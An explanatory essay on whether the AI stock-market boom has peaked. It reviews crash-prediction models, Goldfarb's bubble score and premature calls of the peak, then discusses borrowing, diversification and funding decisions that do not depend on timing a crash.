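*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) checked the formula against 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Sornette and a colleague had used earlier crashes to work out which values the fitted numbers should take before a crash. Only seven of the 11 matched, although the study concluded that the formula could have predicted one of the large falls. *The timing of the popping* (2016) argues that earlier studies had published only the successful predictions. Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) did report highly significant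 results on data they had not used to build their method, but Sornette's own group ran that test.

### Eight out of eight

In October 2025 Goldfarb gave AI the full 8 points on the scale that he and Kirsch had based on their four factors.

Share prices rose for most of another year. The Nasdaq stood at about 23,600 in late October 2025 and peaked at about 27,600 in early October 2026. On 4 December 2026, after the fall, it was still about 2% higher than when Goldfarb gave his score. Nvidia did worse, with its market value dropping from over $5 trillion in late October 2025 to below $4 trillion at the start of December 2026.

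The score doesn't show when a peak will come. It had been unclear for some time who would profit from AI, AI companies were already listed and the story was already popular, so AI would probably have scored nearly as high in 2024. And once a technology has the maximum score of 8, its score cannot rise as the peak approaches.

### Early announcements of the peak

People have announced the end of the AI boom several times. The table compares the Nasdaq's level on four of those occasions, including Goldfarb's score, with its later peak and its level on 4 December 2026.

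| Date | Why people thought AI had peaked | Nasdaq then | Rise to the October 2026 peak | Change by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | Doubts about AI's returns, and a worldwide fall in shares | 16,200 | +70% | +49% |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that it said was cheap to train | 19,342 | +43% | +25% |
| 19 August 2025 | A disappointing launch of GPT-5 and the report that 95% of AI pilots had failed | 21,315 | +29% | +13% |
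| 27 October 2025 | Goldfarb's score of 8 out of 8 | 23,637 | +17% | +2% |

The DeepSeek announcement looked like the strongest of these at the time. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, then the largest one-day loss of market value for any company, because investors reasoned that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The Nasdaq had fallen a further fifth by 8 April 2025, though mainly because of new American tariffs. It then recovered, and the hyperscalers kept raising their spending on chips.

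In August 2025, people were disappointed partly by what AI could do, but its capabilities then improved faster than most forecasters had expected. By November, investors were still starkly divided over whether there was a bubble (Euronews, 2025).

This list is unfair to people who announce peaks, because it includes only announcements that came too early. Somebody predicts a crash in almost every month of a boom, so when one comes, somebody will have predicted it shortly before. Anyone who announced the peak in the first week of October 2026 has been right so far, but probably had no better evidence than people who announced it in January 2025.

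Alan Greenspan's 1996 warning about share prices is the classic example of how hard it is to recognise a peak in advance. On 3 December the economist Robert Shiller told the Federal Reserve that prices were irrationally high, and two days later Greenspan, its chairman, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed them too far. According to Advisor Perspectives' *is it possible to identify bubbles can investors profit from this* (2017), an index of American stock market wealth stood at 1,518 on the day of Shiller's warning and reached 3,191 in September 2000. It fell to 1,739 in March 2003, but an investor who had ignored the warning was still 15% ahead. In 2002 Greenspan concluded that it was very difficult to identify a bubble definitively until it burst.

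Shiller and Greenspan were right that a large fall was coming, but that does not show that prices were already too high in 1996. Prices can overshoot later even if they were not too high when critics first warned about them, because value keeps growing in the meantime.

### Decisions that don't need a date

Anyone who wants to profit from a crash needs to know when it will come. Someone who sold short $100 of computer hardware shares in March 1999 would have owed $213 at the peak. By March 2001 the same position would have made $32, but few lenders would have waited that long. An investor who sells to buy back at a lower price has a similar problem, and so does a company that delays building a data centre in the hope of cheaper chips.

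Other decisions, most clearly whether to borrow, depend mostly on how likely a fall is and how much damage it would do. If an investor borrows half the money to buy $100,000 of AI shares, a 40% fall leaves $60,000 of shares and, once the loan is repaid, $10,000 of the investor's own $50,000. Without the loan, the investor would lose 40% of their money rather than 80%. A chance of about one in two of such a fall is a good reason not to borrow, whenever the fall comes.

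Savers who own index funds can use the same reasoning. Euronews reported that AI-related shares had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since November 2022, and Basele and colleagues warn that index-fund holders may wrongly assume they are safely diversified. A saver who needs the money next year can move some of it into safer assets now. This reduces the chance of having to sell after a crash, but it probably won't raise the average return, since Greenwood and colleagues found that returns after run-ups were about the same as the market's.

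For companies, the equivalent question is how long their money will last. A start-up that expects a slump at some point can raise two years of funding instead of one and avoid loans that fall due all at once. A business that depends on an AI supplier can keep its data in a form it can move to another supplier. A bank that has lent to data centre developers can work out which of them would fail if AI shares fell by 40%, then hold enough capital to cover the loss.
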